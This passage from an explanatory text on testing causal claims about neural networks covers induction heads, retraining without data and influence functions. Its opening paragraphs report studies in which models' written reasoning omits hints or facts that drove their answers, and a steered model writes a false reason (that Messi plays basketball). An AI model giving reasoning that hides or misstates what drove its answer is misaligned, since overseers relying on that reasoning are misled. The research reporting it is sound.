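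They also tested whether the fact influenced the answer without changing the written reasoning. They took reasoning written without the fact, found the point where the model settled on an answer, and only then added the fact to the record. This produced about 7 per cent of the total effect for sex and 14 per cent for the other entry. So most of the influence seems to have worked by changing what the model wrote, even though the text did not mention the fact.

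Macar and colleagues found a similar result with hints. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and chose 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. When they copied the beginning of each response into a prompt without the hint, the model became more likely to give the hinted answer, and the effect usually grew gradually as they copied more. The written reasoning therefore affected the answer, even though it omitted the hint, which was one reason the reasoning favoured that answer.

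A model can also write a false reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers changed a model's activations to push it towards answering "yes" to a question about sport. The model then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly.

Such omissions are not universal. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that when a misleading hint influenced openly available reasoning models, all but 11.8 per cent of responses acknowledged it in the reasoning, the final answer or both. Bürger and colleagues suggest that text will reliably reveal an influence when the model has to devote many consecutive steps to it. Sex and the thyroxine entry may not have needed that many steps, and the group's experiments did not test an influence that does.

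## Whether an event in training was necessary for a later ability

Some causal claims about neural networks explain how a network developed, for example that it gained an ability because it was trained on certain data or because it had first formed a certain internal structure. To test such a claim, a researcher has to train the network again without the data or while preventing the structure from forming.

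Ablating a part of the finished network tests whether the ability depends on that part now, not whether it could have developed without it. An arch needs scaffolding only during construction, and a roof may rest on a beam that the builders could have done without. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating an attention head shows that the head is necessary at that stage of training, but not that its formation caused the ability to develop.

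### Induction heads and the timing of their formation

The best-studied case concerns *induction heads*, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head raises the score of "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. This normally takes two heads. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head then finds the token marked "Mrs" and copies it.

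Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning*, which is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Their main evidence came from timing, a changed architecture and ablation.

In models with more than one layer, the measure of in-context learning rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. In one-layer models, no induction heads formed and in-context learning barely developed.

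This is a correlation, like the one between a falling barometer and a storm. Olsson and colleagues point out that both changes could follow from a third, such as the model learning to combine its layers. The data could also be a common cause. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that whether induction heads form depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of words recur in the training text. Repetitive text might also teach a model other ways of using context.

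The second kind of evidence comes from an intervention in which Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could match on the previous token as well as the current one. This lets a single layer do what an induction head does. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is stronger evidence than timing, but the alteration gives every head extra information about the previous token, which could help in other ways. The experiment also shows that making induction easier leads to the improvement, which is closer to showing that induction is sufficient than that it is necessary.

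The third kind of evidence is ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They regard ablation as their strongest evidence, but they had no ablation results for their largest models. Ablation also shows only what a trained model needs when it runs.

### Which heads carry in-context learning

Later work suggests that the answer depends on how in-context learning is defined. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, also tested whether models could pick up a task from ten examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose activations encode the task. Inserting those activations into the model as it processes a prompt with scrambled examples helps it answer correctly.

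Induction heads and function vector heads overlap somewhat in behaviour, so Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, whereas removing function vector heads reduced it a lot. Induction heads generally mattered more on Olsson and colleagues' measure.

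Induction heads still matter for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating them reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before ablation, but better than chance.

Induction heads could also have been necessary for learning a later mechanism, even if the trained model no longer needs them. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models through training and found that many function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, while none changed in the other direction. They conjecture that induction heads make the function vector mechanism easier to learn. Their observations fit this conjecture, but they had not trained a model without induction heads.

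Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to testing whether an event in training was necessary for a later ability. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction errors, but they trained a 1-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token it could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7 per cent of the text. After 5,000 steps, the model repeated random sequences with 13.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for a normally trained model. When they instead ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, accuracy was 93.5 per cent, so the drop did not come merely from having less to learn from.

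They then tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with theirs. By the end of training, the altered model averaged 19.5 per cent and the normal one 20.6. In some tasks, the right answer can appear among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the normal one 15.1. The altered model had also developed function vector heads.

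The sudden formation of many strong induction heads was not necessary for this ability. The experiment does not show that a model could do without induction heads entirely, because weaker versions remained. At some point, 12 of the normal model's 128 heads scored above 80 per cent on a test of matching repeated patterns, compared with one in the altered model. The main results come from a single run of each kind, although two further runs showed similar trends.

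### Suppressing a structure while the network learns

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) directly suppressed an internal structure in BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. Early in training, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly start attending to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

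To find out whether the second change needed the first, they changed the training objective to penalize attention between related words. They kept the penalty throughout one set of runs and removed it after 3,000 steps in another. In a third set, they rewarded such attention. The table gives averages over three random seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Attention to related words | Grammar test | Prediction error |
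|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 74% | 1.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 67% | 2.02 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 75% | 1.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 74% | 2.39 |

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. The result supports only the narrower claim that it was necessary for the last few points of accuracy, since the network without it still scored 67 per cent, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The penalty used to suppress the structure may also have lowered accuracy directly, because any method of judging grammar might need to attend to related words. A network that never forms the structure lacks it both while learning and in use, so we cannot tell from full suppression when its absence mattered.

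Temporarily suppressing the structure with a penalty shows that it did not have to begin forming at its usual time. After brief suppression, the structure even appeared sooner once the penalty was removed, and prediction error was slightly lower, though that advantage faded with longer training. After longer suppression, the abrupt change never happened. By then, at around step 6,000, the model had adopted another strategy, which seems to compete with the usual one. Models did worst if the penalty ended during that switch. Anyone claiming that a structure was necessary therefore has to specify when it was missing and for how long.

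Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of the structure and the model's abilities across ordinary training runs with different seeds. Anyone relying on that comparison might have concluded that the structure did not matter.

### Removing data and training again

The direct way to test a claim about data is to remove the data, train again and compare the two models. This matters to developers who want to prevent certain abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), for example, filters medical text out of the training data to keep a model from acquiring medical abilities while preserving its knowledge of biology.

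Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed sentences that showed particular points of grammar from the training data. One point was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore"). A model trained on 5.6 billion tokens preferred the correct sentence 86 per cent of the time. A model trained without the relevant sentences did so 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

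Facts were harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues took 3,221 facts, each linking two things that appear together in Wikipedia at least ten times. A model trained on Wikipedia learned 20.5 per cent of them, or about 660. For each fact it had learned, they removed from the training text every sentence that mentioned both things, and many that mentioned only the rarer one. The retrained model's score fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 100 facts.

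That small drop is the net result of larger changes. The retrained model could not recall 261 facts that the first one could, so it must have gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the loss of competing answers. With Warsaw gone from the data, for example, a model is less likely to choose it over Prague as the Czech capital. About 400 facts survived the removal, which suggests that the model could learn them from other sentences, although the filter may have missed some mentions.

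Some of the changes may also be due to chance. The two models started from the same weights but were trained on their data in different orders, and there was only one run of each. Without a second run on the full data, we can't tell how many facts would have changed anyway.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining once for every sentence in a large corpus is impossible, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*. The influence of a training example on an output is the rate at which the output would change if the example counted for slightly more in training. The estimate for removing a set of examples is then:

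predicted output = actual output − sum of the influences of the removed examples

Most methods estimate these influences from the finished model, using assumptions that usually don't hold for neural networks, such as that training has reached a minimum of the error. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets them as the trained model's response to extra weight on a training sentence, rather than as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

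In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead calculate the influences exactly by tracing each example's effect through every training step. They checked their predictions by removing a random 1 per cent of the data and retraining. For an image classifier, the predicted and actual errors had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

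These results are impressive, but the experiment covered only a further round of training on an already trained language model. The predictions got worse as more data was removed. The method also requires small changes to the training data to have smooth effects, so it is likely to have trouble with an ability that appears suddenly. Adding up influences also gives wrong predictions when data is redundant, as the merged fires were. If two sentences each teach the same fact, removing either one changes almost nothing, so the sum wrongly predicts that removing both would also change almost nothing.

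Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of the older methods in another way, by checking whether the sentences with the highest influence contained the material they had removed. Up to 86 per cent of the top ten did for one point of grammar, but at most 30 per cent did for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35 per cent for facts. The other sentences were often indirectly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The test shows what kind of sentence the methods pick out, but not whether the model would have failed without those sentences.

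### What to hold fixed

Training starts from random weights and usually uses the data in random order, and both can affect which abilities appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier findings that models of the same size either solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on the random seed. Its own experiments use ten runs at each of five model sizes.

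Because of this randomness, Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish two questions. One is how a new model trained without the data would turn out on average. The other is how this particular model would have turned out without the data, and answering it requires using the same starting weights and data order. An answer to the first is a type claim, and an answer to the second is a token claim.

Even with the seed and order fixed, removing data leaves a gap, and there are several ways to deal with it.

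| What happens to the gap | What else changes |
|---|---|
| The examples keep their places but count for nothing | Some training steps use less data |
| Later examples move up and training ends sooner | The contents of each step and the length of training |
| Other text replaces the examples | The model also learns from the new text |
| The model rereads some of the remaining text | The model sees that text more often |

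None of these is correct for every purpose. Someone deciding whether to license a collection of books, for example, should compare training on the books with training on whatever would replace them.

Every option also changes the proportions of what remains, which can itself affect the result. According to *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), filtering can make a model lose a rare rule without removing any examples of it. A useful control is to remove the same amount of unrelated data, as Şahin and colleagues did when they ignored random tokens.

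### Nine runs in ten against three in ten

Suppose researchers train a model ten times with certain data and ten times with unrelated text in its place. An ability appears in nine of the runs with the data and in three of the runs without it.

This is good evidence for the type claim that the data makes the ability more likely. If the data made no difference, nine or more of the twelve successes would fall in the first group by chance only about once in a hundred times. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent with the data, and from about 7 to 65 per cent without it.

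The results also show that the data is not necessary for the ability in general, since three runs produced the ability without it. The data is also not sufficient, since one run included it and did not produce the ability. Both conclusions apply to models of this size trained in this way. A larger model might acquire the ability more often without the data.

If we treat the observed rates as exact, the probability of necessity is between 2/3 and 7/9. This is the probability that the data was necessary for the ability in any given one of the nine successful runs.

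We can see where these numbers come from if the researchers used the same ten seeds for both groups. Three seeds succeeded without the data. At most one of them can be the seed that failed with it, so two or three of the nine runs that succeeded with the data would have succeeded without it. The data was therefore necessary in the other six or seven. The totals don't show which ones, but the researchers can find out by comparing each seed's two runs.

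Nobody could make that comparison for Ann's headache, but here it gives an exact answer if the starting weights, data order and hardware arithmetic are the same in both runs. The answer may still be fragile. Suppose the model trained from one seed loses the ability without the data, but also loses it in half of the reruns that keep the data and replace some other text of the same length. The data was necessary in that run, given what replaced it, but so was a good deal of text unrelated to the ability. The researchers would have to run the control several times for that one seed to find this out.

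The number of training runs needed for such checks grows quickly. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that left out 50 training examples one at a time. Repeating it with 50 seeds to average out the randomness took 2,550 training runs, on a small model and only 1,024 passages of text. When a model is too expensive to train twice, the evidence has to come from smaller models, and it better supports a claim about what such data usually does than a claim about that one model.
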